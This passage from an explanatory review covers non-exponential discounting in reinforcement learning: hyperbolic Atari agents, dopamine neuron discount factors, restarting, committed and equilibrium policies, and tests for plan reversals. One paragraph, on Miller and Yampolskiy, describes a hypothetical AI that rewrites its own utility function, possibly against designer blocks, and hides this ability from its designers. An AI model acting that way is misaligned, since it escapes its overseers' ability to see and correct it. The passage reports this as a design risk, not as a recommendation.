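Fedus and colleagues also gave the agent wrong beliefs about the risk. The true k was 0.05, and the error was 0.493 when the agent used 0.1, 0.814 when it used 0.025, and 1.281 when it used 0.2. They conclude that a hyperbolic agent is more reliable even when k is wrong by a factor of two. This holds against most of the single gammas, but the best one had an error of 0.566, which is lower than the error of the agent that used 0.025.

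In a further test, the true hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for a well-chosen gamma of 0.975. The error was 0.470 for a gamma of 0.95 and 4.029 for 0.99.

Pathworld is a favourable test for the method. The main experiment uses the hazard distribution for which hyperbolic discounting is exactly right. The agent also makes only one choice, so it cannot abandon a plan, and the policy after that choice is the same for every gamma.

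### The Atari test

Fedus and colleagues then applied the method to Atari 2600 games, a standard test for reinforcement learning agents. They started from Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, and added an output for each gamma. The resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, acts on the combined hyperbolic values. It did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

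Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values for many gammas and acts on hyperbolic values. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of values but chooses actions using only the largest gamma. It performed nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. Hyper-Rainbow's improvement over Rainbow therefore seems to come from learning values for many gammas, not from acting on hyperbolic values.

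Learning many horizons serves here as an auxiliary task, a set of extra predictions that the agent learns mainly to improve the shared part of its network. Fedus and colleagues tested Multi-Rainbow on 60 games. Its final score was higher than Rainbow's on 39 games, tied on 3 and lower on 18. Some differences were very large, such as a rise from about 11,800 to 65,000 on *Seaquest* and a fall from about 21,600 to 900 on *Private Eye*.

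The benefit also depended on the rest of the agent. When Fedus and colleagues added the extra horizons to C51, a simpler agent, it improved on 9 of 10 games. The extra horizons worked less well with prioritised replay, which repeats past experiences more often when the agent's predictions about them were badly wrong. To decide what to repeat, they had averaged the prediction errors across all gammas. Preliminary runs that used only the error for the largest gamma looked better.

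The Atari experiment provides little evidence about whether hyperbolic discounting is useful in general. Fedus and colleagues point out that the games involve a narrow kind of risk, because they are stable and repetitive and much of their randomness comes from occasionally repeating the agent's previous action.

The listed settings, ten gammas up to 0.99 and a k of 0.01, also keep the agent's discounting far from a true hyperbola. With this k, a hyperbolic agent should give a reward 100 steps away half the weight of an immediate one, but averaging over gammas up to 0.99 can give it at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Hyper-Rainbow therefore discounted more steeply than Multi-Rainbow, whose actions depended on the largest gamma alone. The experiment compared two fairly similar ways of discounting, so it could not show what effect the slow decline of a real hyperbola would have.

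### What several horizons reveal

A set of exponential values contains information that a single value does not. With a gamma of 0.9, a value of 5.9 could mean 10 points in five steps or 8.1 points in three. If the agent also has the value for a gamma of 0.6, it can distinguish the two cases. The value for 0.9 is 7.6 times the value for 0.6 when the reward is five steps away, but only 3.4 times when it is three steps away, whatever the size of the reward.

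Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether a network can use the information in values learned with different discount factors (gammas). A simulated agent learned values on a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. The network received only the agent's values at the start of the track. With values for gammas of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, it could estimate both when the reward would come, regardless of its size, and the reward's hyperbolic value. With a single gamma, it could not reliably estimate either.

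Several horizons can also help an agent with little experience. A high gamma is needed to detect a distant reward, but it also adds the random rewards before and after it to the estimate. A low gamma gives clearer estimates when the important reward is near. In a 2023 preprint of the same work, Masset and colleagues put an agent in a maze with two important choices, one far from a large reward and one close to it. The agent made the best choice 83 per cent of the time with one gamma and 94 per cent with two.

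These results suggest why extra horizons might improve an Atari agent's learned features, though Masset and colleagues did not test Atari games. Both their model and Fedus and colleagues' method require a rule for combining the horizons. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to choose the mixture in each state instead of fixing it in advance.

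### Discount factors in dopamine neurons

Animals may also learn with many gammas. Neuroscientists have long compared the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons with the prediction error in reinforcement learning, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the difference between the agent's updated estimate of its future rewards and its earlier prediction. The standard model uses one gamma for all the neurons, so it doesn't explain why animals make hyperbolic choices.

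Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with a drop of water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, including a strong enough response to the odours. On average, the neurons responded less to odours that signalled a longer delay. Some responded strongly only to the odour that signalled the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay increased.

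Exponential functions fitted the individual neurons better than hyperbolic functions did. The estimated gammas had a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. For a reward 3.75 seconds away, a neuron with a gamma one standard deviation below the mean would respond at 2 per cent of its full strength, and a neuron with a gamma one standard deviation above the mean would respond at 38 per cent.

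An earlier study found hyperbolic discounting in single dopamine neurons. Masset and colleagues think this result was biased because the study used responses to unannounced rewards to represent a delay of zero. Such responses are typically large, partly because the reward is a surprise, which makes the initial decline with delay look steeper.

They also estimated the timing of the water from the neurons' combined responses, in effect reversing the integral. The estimates closely matched the true delays, and this match disappeared when they shuffled the neurons' identities. The estimates were better than those from a single-gamma model for the three longer delays, but not for the shortest.

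A separate experiment tested whether the differences between neurons persist in another task. Thirteen mice watched a virtual corridor move past them and received water at the end, 7.35 seconds after the movement began. As the reward approached, activity rose in some of the 90 dopamine neurons, fell in others, and changed direction partway in others.

Different gammas can produce this variety from the same values. Suppose the value of the mouse's position grows by 25% at each step, for example from 1 to 1.25. The prediction error is then zero with a gamma of 0.8, +0.125 with 0.9 and −0.125 with 0.7. As the values grow, the nonzero errors grow in size too, so activity rises in neurons with the highest gamma and falls in those with the lowest. The fitted gammas had a mean of 0.42 per second and a standard deviation of 0.23.

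Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. The gammas they estimated separately from each task had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that a neuron's discount factor is partly a property of the cell. The correlation is moderate, so the task or measurement error must also affect the estimates.

The brain could combine many exponential values into a hyperbolic one, but the experiments don't yet show that it does, nor do they connect these neurons to hyperbolic choices. The mice never had to choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Masset and colleagues measured the animals' own discounting by how often they licked in anticipation, and this measure did not correlate with the discounting of individual neurons.

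A study by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, published in *Nature* alongside Masset and colleagues' study, also found a range of discount factors. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), they trained mice to associate odours with rewards of different sizes or delays and recorded dozens of dopamine neurons. The neurons differed in how much they responded to delayed rewards and, separately, in how strongly they responded to unexpectedly large ones. Their combined activity predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour, which the discounting of single neurons in Masset and colleagues' study did not.

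Sousa and colleagues also found that the neurons' discounting changed with the environment. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards but kept their order from steepest to shallowest discounting. This stable order fits the correlation between tasks that Masset and colleagues found. The change in discounting differs from Fedus and colleagues' agent, whose gammas stay fixed throughout training.

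## Choosing actions when the discount function is not exponential

Under any sliding discount function other than the exponential, the best policy can depend on when the agent judges it, so a designer has to decide what "best" means. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes three policies with an example about a gym.

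The agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. If it buys, it can then go home for 0 or exercise for −16, and exercise brings a reward of 30 one step later. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so this is the best plan. But once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

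At each step, a restarting policy reapplies the discount weights from the current time and takes the first action of the plan that now looks best. A committed policy carries out the plan that was best at the start. An equilibrium policy takes the action that is best given what the agent will actually do later.

| Policy | What the agent does | Rewards | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting | buys, then goes home | −1, 0 | −1 |
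| Committed | buys, then exercises | −1, −16, 30 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | goes home | 0 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate call the restarting, committed and equilibrium policies naive, resolute and sophisticated, respectively. They distinguish them because they want to infer people's goals from behaviour, and the same goals can produce different behaviour under each policy. They prove that the three coincide under exponential discounting, and that all three exist in any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. In such tasks, a restarting or equilibrium policy can always be stationary, but a committed policy may have to act differently in the same state depending on when the agent reaches it.

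### Starting afresh at every step

The hyperbolic agent that Fedus and colleagues built follows a restarting policy. The main argument for this policy is practical, since the agent needs no clock and can learn with the usual one-step updates. A designer can also stop and restart the agent in the middle of a task without changing its preferences. If the weights are nearly exponential, or the environment offers few tempting choices, the agent loses little by replanning. The policy is also a natural model of people and animals that break their plans.

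The objection is that the agent may never obtain the values it relies on. The integral identity gives the hyperbolic value of one fixed policy. A restarting agent uses such a value to choose its first action, but one step later it resets its discount weights, maximises again and may stop following that policy. In the gym example, buying the membership looked worthwhile only because the estimate included the benefits of exercise.

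The result can be a policy that is not optimal under any discount function that gives the first reward a positive weight. The restarting agent receives −1 and then 0, while going home at once would have given it 0, which is a higher return under every such function. Moghimi and colleagues call the method "theoretically incoherent" for this reason, although they accept that it can work in practice.

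They also object that a stationary policy cannot produce preference reversals. Such a policy cannot make behaviour change with age, but a restarting agent can still reverse its plans, as the gym example shows.

### Following the plan made at the start

A committed policy maximises the expected total of d(t)rₜ, with the weights counted from the start of the task. It is also the right policy if the discount function describes an unknown risk of termination, because the agent should then update its beliefs about that risk as it survives. People often need deadlines or savings plans to stick to a decision, but a designer can build the commitment into a program. The designer still has to justify letting the preferences at the start govern everything that follows.

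To compute this policy, we can measure the remaining rewards at step t in units that give a reward at step t a weight of 1:

Vₜ = [d(t)rₜ + d(t + 1)rₜ₊₁ + d(t + 2)rₜ₊₂ + …] / d(t)

The first term is rₜ. The rest equals Vₜ₊₁ multiplied by d(t + 1)/d(t), which we can call the one-step factor f(t). If the agent chooses the best action at every later step, its Q-values satisfy a time-dependent Bellman equation:

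Qₜ(s, a) = E[ r + f(t) max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′. If the task has a known last step, the agent can start there and work backwards.

We can check the recursion with rewards of 4, 6 and 8 and hyperbolic weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. The one-step factors are the ratios of successive weights, 2/3 and 3/4. Working backwards gives values of 8, then 6 + 3/4 × 8 = 12, then 4 + 2/3 × 12 = 12, which is the correct hyperbolic return. The recursion works because the second step uses a factor of 3/4 instead of restarting the weights and using 2/3 again.

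Moghimi and colleagues also adapt the method of learning many exponential values. Suppose the discount function is a weighted sum of exponentials, d(t) = Σᵢ wᵢγᵢᵗ. Seen from step t, a reward j steps later has the relative weight

d(t + j)/d(t) = Σᵢ [wᵢγᵢᵗ/d(t)] γᵢʲ

The agent can therefore combine its exponential values as before, but at age t it must use the weights wᵢγᵢᵗ/d(t) instead of wᵢ. If each γᵢ is a possible chance of surviving a step, these weights are the agent's updated beliefs after surviving t steps.

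The table shows this calculation for two gammas, 0.5 and 0.9, that start with equal weight. The last column gives the value of 15 points three steps later, which the agent compares with 10 points immediately.

| Age | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.9 | One-step factor | Value of the 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 8.8 |
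| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.90 | 10.9 |

If the choice arises at step 5, both a committed and a restarting agent plan at the start to wait for the 15 points. At step 5, the committed agent values them at 10.5, so it waits. The restarting agent still uses the weights in the first row, so it values them at 6.4 and takes the 10 points.

The full method also covers risk-averse agents. Such an agent's attitude to a gamble can depend on what it has already earned, so Moghimi and colleagues add a running total of past rewards to the state. In their grid of targets, hyperbolic weights make a risk-neutral agent stop earlier. The same weights lead two risk-averse agents to later targets, because the weights decline slowly at long delays and so make a safe, distant reward more attractive.

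### The Atari comparison

Moghimi and colleagues compared a committed hyperbolic agent with a restarting one on 50 Atari games. Both agents learned values for ten gammas and used a k of 0.05. The committed agent also received the time step as an input because its weights depend on age. They trained each agent three times on each game, with 40 million frames per run, a fifth of the usual length.

The committed agent scored higher than the restarting agent on 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89 per cent and a median of 18.14 per cent. To test how much of this improvement came from knowing the time, the experiments included a second restarting agent that received the time step. The committed agent scored higher than this one on 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.73 per cent. The experiments also included two agents trained to act on exponential values.

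| Committed agent compared with | Does the other agent see the time? | Games on which the committed agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting hyperbolic | no | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Restarting hyperbolic | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Ten gammas, acts on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single gamma of 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

More than half of the original advantage disappears when both agents see the step count. Unlike some Atari tests, the setup did not repeat actions at random, so the step count probably helped an agent predict what came next.

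The committed agent's remaining advantage could come from farsightedness rather than consistency. As a game continues, the age-dependent weights shift towards the largest gammas, so the agent becomes more farsighted. This alone could raise its score, because Moghimi and colleagues measured how much reward the agents collected in a game, not its hyperbolically discounted value. The agent that always acts on the largest gamma is evidence against this explanation, because it is even more farsighted and did worse on 36 games. However, it did not receive the time as an input. Testing an agent that always acts on the largest gamma and also receives the time would separate the two explanations.

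The experiment suggests that a committed policy is practical at this scale. Learning ten horizons added less than 5 per cent to the training time. In the grid example, ten gammas were enough to find the right plan for all three attitudes to risk, while three were enough for only one.

### Tasks without a last step

Working backwards requires a last step. In an endless task with a constant gamma, the agent can instead start from any estimates and rely on contraction. The contraction property fails with hyperbolic weights because the one-step discount factor approaches 1, so no number below 1 bounds it at every step. With k = 0.5, for example, the factor is 0.667 at the start, 0.923 at step 10, 0.990 at step 100 and 0.999 at step 1,000.

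Moghimi and colleagues fix this problem by capping the one-step factor at a value below 1. With k = 0.5 and a cap of 0.99, the weights are hyperbolic for the first 97 steps and exponential after that. The agent can solve the exponential part as an ordinary task with a stationary policy, then work backwards through the first 97 steps.

The cap reduces the weight the agent gives to rewards in the distant future. At step 1,000, the hyperbolic weight is about 0.002 and the capped weight is about 0.000002. A finite mixture of exponentials has a similar cap, because its one-step factor cannot exceed its largest gamma.

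Moghimi and colleagues also bound the loss when an agent with one common form of risk aversion ignores risk after a chosen step. The bound shrinks with the square of the remaining discount weight. It applies to the capped weights, so it does not include the effect of the cap itself.

### The committed policy in continuous time

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives a similar equation for an agent that can act at any moment. The discount function is now a chance of survival, and h(t) is the hazard rate at time t. During a short time Δ, the agent earns a reward of RΔ and survives with probability 1 − h(t)Δ. The value of state x at time t is therefore

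V(x, t) = max E[ RΔ + (1 − h(t)Δ) V(x′, t + Δ) ]

If we subtract V(x, t) from both sides, divide by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero, we get

h(t) V(x, t) = max [ R + expected rate of change of V ]

This is a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The rate of change includes both the movement of the state and the passing of time. Under exponential discounting, h is constant, and the value depends on time only through the state if the environment's rules do not change.

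We can check the equation with the Gamma belief of shape 2 and mean hazard 0.5. After surviving until t, the agent expects a hazard rate of 2/(4 + t). If it earns 1 per unit of time whatever it does, its value is its expected remaining lifetime, 4 + t. The left side is then 2. The right side is also 2, because the reward is 1 and the value grows at a rate of 1.

For harder problems, the paper uses a neural network to estimate the value from the state and the time. The training program samples random states and times, measures the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce it. This method needs a model of how actions change the state, whereas the Atari agents learned from experience alone.

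### Agents that anticipate their own choices

A committed policy is of little use if the agent will replan anyway. The strongest argument for an equilibrium policy is that the agent has no reason to leave it, even if it can reconsider at every step. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by the discount weights for the agent's age at that step. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no player can gain by changing only its own action.

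Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists for any discount matrix, under the assumptions of their consistency theorem. They first remove all rewards after some step T and work backwards from the last player. They then repeat this for larger and larger T. Since the agent has finitely many actions and observations, some first action must recur in infinitely many of these solutions. Among those solutions, some set of second actions must also recur infinitely often, and so on. The recurring choices form a complete policy, which is an equilibrium of the original task because the removed rewards become negligible as T grows.

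This policy keeps the agent from postponing forever. With a look-ahead of two steps and a single reward that grows from 1/2 towards 1, the game has exactly two equilibria. In one, the players at odd steps collect the reward and those at even steps wait. In the other, the roles are reversed. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 at step 2 in the second, while a restarting agent gets nothing. The first player prefers the second equilibrium, but in general the players may disagree about which equilibrium to follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

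An equilibrium can also be worse for every player than some other policy. Suppose the manager with the ageing bus engine discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and the engine has high mileage. Keeping it for one more period and replacing it promptly from then on is worth 2.53, while replacing it now is worth 2.39, so the manager plans to replace it next period. A restarting manager makes the same plan every period and never replaces the engine, and never replacing it is worth only 1.28.

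Suppose the manager instead anticipates these choices. Waiting is better if later managers will replace the engine promptly, but if they never will, replacing it now is worth 1.37, against 1.28 for waiting. Neither rule is therefore an equilibrium. The only stationary equilibrium is to replace a high-mileage engine with a probability of about 19 per cent each period, which makes both actions worth 1.75. Every manager would prefer prompt replacement in every period, but each would be tempted to wait one period.

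The managers can do better if their choices depend on history. Suppose they replace the engine promptly until someone fails to, and then follow the 19 per cent rule permanently. Waiting is then worth 1.75 instead of 2.53, so nobody waits. This plan is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, and it is worth 2.39. The same preferences can therefore lead to very different behaviour. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* reports an extreme case, in which Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model.

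A known last period removes most of this ambiguity. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that backward induction then gives a unique equilibrium, apart from ties. Without a last period, computing an exact equilibrium can take time exponential in the size of the problem in the model of *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, where each step has its own gamma. The paper gives an algorithm for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

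### Changing one's own preferences

An agent that expects its later choices to conflict with its current preferences has a reason to change those choices. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider a highly capable AI system that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can take a reward of 16 immediately or wait for a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these rewards are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it wants to wait, but on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it would take the 16.

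If the agent can rewrite its own utility function, it can change the weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1 and the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, so the agent waits. The new weights are equivalent to fixed-origin discounting from the moment of the change, so an agent that starts with inconsistent preferences can commit itself to its plan.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent with time-inconsistent preferences would want to change its utility function to make them consistent, because otherwise it would later make choices that it now ranks as worse. They also list reasons why it might not make the change. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may value its present utility function for its own sake. It may want to hide the ability from its designers, or have more urgent uses for the time. It could also constrain its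 later self in other ways, such as by limiting that self's resources or information. Because these possibilities make an AI system's behaviour hard to predict, they urge designers to choose consistent preferences from the start.

### Learning with quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the committed policy simple. Seen from the start, all later rewards share the factor β, so β doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans for the later steps. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that the best policy takes one special first action and then follows the policy that is optimal under exponential discounting with factor δ. The bus manager's plan to wait once and then replace promptly has this form.

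Eshwar also gives a model-free algorithm that learns two tables, and proves that both converge to the correct values. The first table contains the ordinary Q-values for δ. The agent uses the second only for its first action, and its values are (1 − β) times the immediate reward plus β times the ordinary Q-value.

Learning an equilibrium is harder, because the best action depends on the policy that the agent is still learning. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, present the first model-free algorithm for this problem. It looks for a stationary equilibrium, which may have to randomise. One part of the algorithm estimates the current policy's quasi-hyperbolic Q-values by moving them towards

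r − (1 − β)δr′ + δQ(s′, a′)

where r′ is the reward for the next action. The subtraction is necessary because Q(s′, a′) gives r′ full weight, while from the present step its weight should be βδ. The other part of the algorithm raises the probability of actions whose Q-values exceed the policy's average.

In a two-state example with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the best plan from the first state is worth 19, the equilibrium is worth 18, and constant replanning yields just under 17. In the only stationary equilibrium, the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. When the agent favours one action, the updates make the other look better, which pushes the policy back towards equal probabilities. Eshwar and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges to an isolated point, that point is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it always converges.

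Stronger guarantees exist for related problems. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) proves that policy iteration converges to a smoothed form of equilibrium in continuous time. For an infinite horizon, the proof requires the discount weights to decay at least exponentially and at a high enough rate, which excludes hyperbolic discounting. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies policy iteration and the existence of equilibria in Markov decision processes.

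### A method without a Bellman equation

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* explains when the recursion fails by separating two properties of exponential discounting. The first is that it is multiplicative, meaning that the weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts, each measured from the start of that part. The second is that it is time-homogeneous, which is another name for sliding. Sliding hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 is not multiplicative, because the weights for two one-step delays multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while the weight for a two-step delay is 1/3.

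| Discounting | Multiplicative | Time-homogeneous | Bellman recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | yes | yes | works, same at every age |
| Unknown hazard with updated beliefs | yes | no | works, depends on age |
| Hyperbolic, sliding, constant k | no | yes | fails |
| Hyperbolic, k varies with age | generally no | no | generally fails |

The paper's alternative uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory that identifies good actions from the marginal value of the state. The method first trains a rough policy by simulating whole runs and adjusting the policy to increase the discounted total. When the agent must act, the method simulates many more runs from the current state, counting delays from the current time. For each run, it calculates how much the total would change if the state shifted slightly, then averages the results. It picks the action that maximizes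 the immediate reward plus the action's effect on the state, weighted by this average. The target is the committed policy if the discounting is multiplicative, and an equilibrium otherwise.

The paper tested the method on problems with known or nearly exact solutions. In one, an investor with sliding hyperbolic weights decides how much to consume and how to invest the rest. The method's average error in consumption was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best equation-solving method and 0.47 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The rough policy alone had an error of 0.23, so most of the accuracy came from the second stage.

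The comparison with PPO is uneven because the new method can differentiate through a simulator, while PPO learns only from experience. The need for a differentiable simulator also limits where the new method can be used. It suits smooth problems such as investment or steering, but in an environment like an Atari game, the agent would first have to learn a differentiable model.

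## Whether reinforcement learning agents reverse their plans in practice

An agent whose discount function permits plan reversals may never reverse a plan, because it may never face a choice where the passage of time alone changes which option it prefers. An observer also can't easily tell from behaviour alone whether a running agent has reversed a plan. The observer needs a record of the plan and a later action that departs from it, and must rule out that the departure came from something the agent learned in between or from errors in its search for a plan.

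### What counts as a plan reversal

If a robot plans to use a corridor only when it is open, then turning back because the corridor is blocked follows the plan rather than reversing it. Experimenters can avoid mistaking such behavior for a reversal by using a deterministic environment that the agent knows completely, so that its observations give it no new information.

Search errors can also make an agent depart from its plan. Many planners sample possible futures at random, so two searches from the same state can return different plans. To check for this, an experimenter can repeat the later search with the discount weights the agent used when it made the plan. If the agent still departs from the plan, the cause is the search rather than the discounting.

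An agent that delays a task has not necessarily reversed its plan. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), a simulated student must spend one day writing a report before a deadline, and the penalty for writing rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 7 as the deadline approaches. A policy trained without discounting acts consistently, while one that imitates a language model's choices puts the work off. But a student who writes on the third day may have planned to do so from the start.

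### A simulated agent that procrastinates

Lamont and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions with their approximation of AIμ, the ideal agent that knows its environment. The environment is deterministic and offers two actions. One gives 4 points immediately. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, then gives 1,000 points. Over 200 steps, an agent that always pursues the large reward earns 33,000 points, and one that always takes the small reward earns 792.

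The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples thousands of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step, the program records the planned actions as a string of digits, with 0 for the small reward and 1 for a step towards the large one. It counts an action as inconsistent if the plan made one step earlier specified a different one.

Lamont and colleagues compared only neighbouring steps because the far end of a plan is unreliable, but their test can therefore miss plan reversals. Suppose an agent always plans to start a task two steps from now. At each step it rests, as it had planned one step earlier, so the test detects no reversal even though the agent never starts the task.

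With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward at every gamma up to 0.4 and pursued the large one at every gamma from 0.6. At 0.5 it pursued each some of the time. The test detected no inconsistent actions at any gamma, or with power discounting at an exponent of 1.01. The power-discounting agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes took the small reward and sometimes pursued the large one, and finally pursued only the large one, as an agent with a growing horizon might.

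For hyperbolic discounting, the experiment varied k from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. Only k = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, 200 in total. At every step, the agent's plan was 0111111000, which means taking 4 points now and starting on the large reward at the next step, but it never started. The plan ends in zeros because the search covered only ten steps, which left too few for a second large reward.

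Random search errors would be unlikely to produce the same broken plan 200 times, and the agent had nothing to learn, so its behaviour looks like a real plan reversal. However, it is difficult to attribute the reversal to the discount function.

### Checking the result against the formula

The published formula is the usual hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), with t counted from the current step. If the agent starts toward the large reward now, it receives the 1,000 points at t = 5. With k = 1.8, their weight is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so they are worth 100. The agent should start immediately.

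Waiting one step gains 4 points now but delays the 1,000 points from t = 5 to t = 6. Leaving aside the small rewards at the end of the plan, procrastination therefore requires

4 > 1000 × [d(5) − d(6)]

With k = 1.8, the right side is 15.3, so waiting is a clear mistake. As k rises, the extra step reduces the large reward's value less, but waiting becomes better only when k is above about 8. The table gives the value of each plan over the agent's ten-step look-ahead, including the small rewards.

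| k | Start now | Start next step | Never start | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 | never starts |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 | always plans to start next step |
| 3.0 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 | starts now |
| 10.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 | not tested |

The reported effect of k is also in the wrong direction. A larger k makes a hyperbolic agent less patient, but the agent ignored the large reward when k was below 1.8 and pursued it when k was higher. Swapping the two ranges would not fix the problem, because under the formula, starting to pursue the large reward at the next step is worth more than never starting, even for a very large k.

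The other two experiments don't quite fit their formulas either. With a gamma of 0.5, the large reward is worth 31 points and an endless series of small ones is worth 8, so the agent had little reason to waver. With a gamma of 0.4, the large reward is still worth more, at 10.2 points to 6.7, but the agent took the small ones. With power discounting, the agent should have pursued the large reward from the first step, where the 1,000 points are worth about 164 and six small rewards about 10.

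These discrepancies suggest that the program's discounting differed from the published formulas or that the search made systematic errors. Lamont and colleagues identify the version of the code they used, so someone could rerun it and record the value of each plan to find the cause.

The experiment still shows that a planning program can postpone a task forever while always intending to start at the next step, but it does not show that hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.8 causes this. The calculation itself is better evidence. It gives the plan 0111111000 for any k above about 8, and an agent that computed the published values correctly and replanned at every step would then procrastinate as described.

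### Planners that give in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates agents whose plan reversals follow directly from their design. The agents walk through a grid of streets to choose a place to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut store on the way. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the store.

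Alice and Beth both discount hyperbolically and start counting delays afresh at every step. Alice doesn't foresee that she will do this and follows a restarting policy, while Beth takes her later choices into account, as in an equilibrium policy.

If the donut is worth 10 points and the café meal, three steps beyond it, is worth 15, Alice faces the same choice as the earlier hyperbolic agent with k = 0.5. Ten steps before the donut, she prefers the meal, which she values at 2.00 against 1.67 for the donut, but she switches to the donut when it is fewer than four steps away. Beth foresees this switch. A detour of two extra steps makes the meal worth 1.76, still more than the donut, so she takes the detour. A detour of four extra steps would reduce the meal's value to 1.58, and she would plan to eat the donut.

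If Beth can't avoid the store, she may still make a choice she would have liked to prevent. Evans and colleagues call this choosing inconsistently. It is not a plan reversal in the sense used here, because she predicted the choice and never planned to do otherwise.

The simulated agents also choose partly at random. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected discounted value and α controls the noise. With α = 1, an agent choosing between options worth 2.00 and 1.67 picks the better one only 58 per cent of the time. Such an agent might walk towards the café and then turn away by chance.

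This makes plan reversals difficult to identify from a path alone. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers an agent's preferences from its path. From Alice's path, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she failed to predict her own discounting. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have made her detour because she wanted to eat there and learned on the way that it was closed.

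Observing several choices helps to infer an agent's preferences, but may not settle them. In one example, an agent chooses donuts twice and the café once. The program that infers its preferences gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, and this probability rises if the program starts out expecting less noise. These simulations show how plan reversals would look in a simple environment, but because the agents are programmed to reverse their plans, the simulations don't show how often a trained agent would do so.

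### Trained agents

The closest tests of trained deep networks are the Atari experiments by Fedus and colleagues and Moghimi and colleagues. Both include hyperbolic agents that restart their discount weights at every step and could therefore reverse their plans. But the experiments compare scores, and a low score could come from poor learning, short-sightedness or reversed plans.

A network that outputs Q-values also has no explicit plan to compare with its actions, so an experimenter would have to construct one. In a game without random events, the experimenter could save the game's state and play from it twice, first with the discount weights counted from the saved moment and then with weights that restart at every step. The first difference between the two sequences of actions would be a candidate for a plan reversal, but the experimenter would still need to check that errors in the learned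 values didn't cause it.

Even a confirmed reversal might not be caused by discounting. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) studies investors who want a high average return and a low variance. Suppose a coin toss gives nothing on tails and a choice between 10 and 15 points on heads. An agent that maximises the average minus one tenth of the variance plans to take the 10 points, because that plan scores 2.5 and planning to take the 15 scores 1.9. Once the coin has landed heads, neither option involves any risk, so the agent takes the 15. The plan already specified what to do on heads, so this is a reversal and not just a response to the result of the toss.

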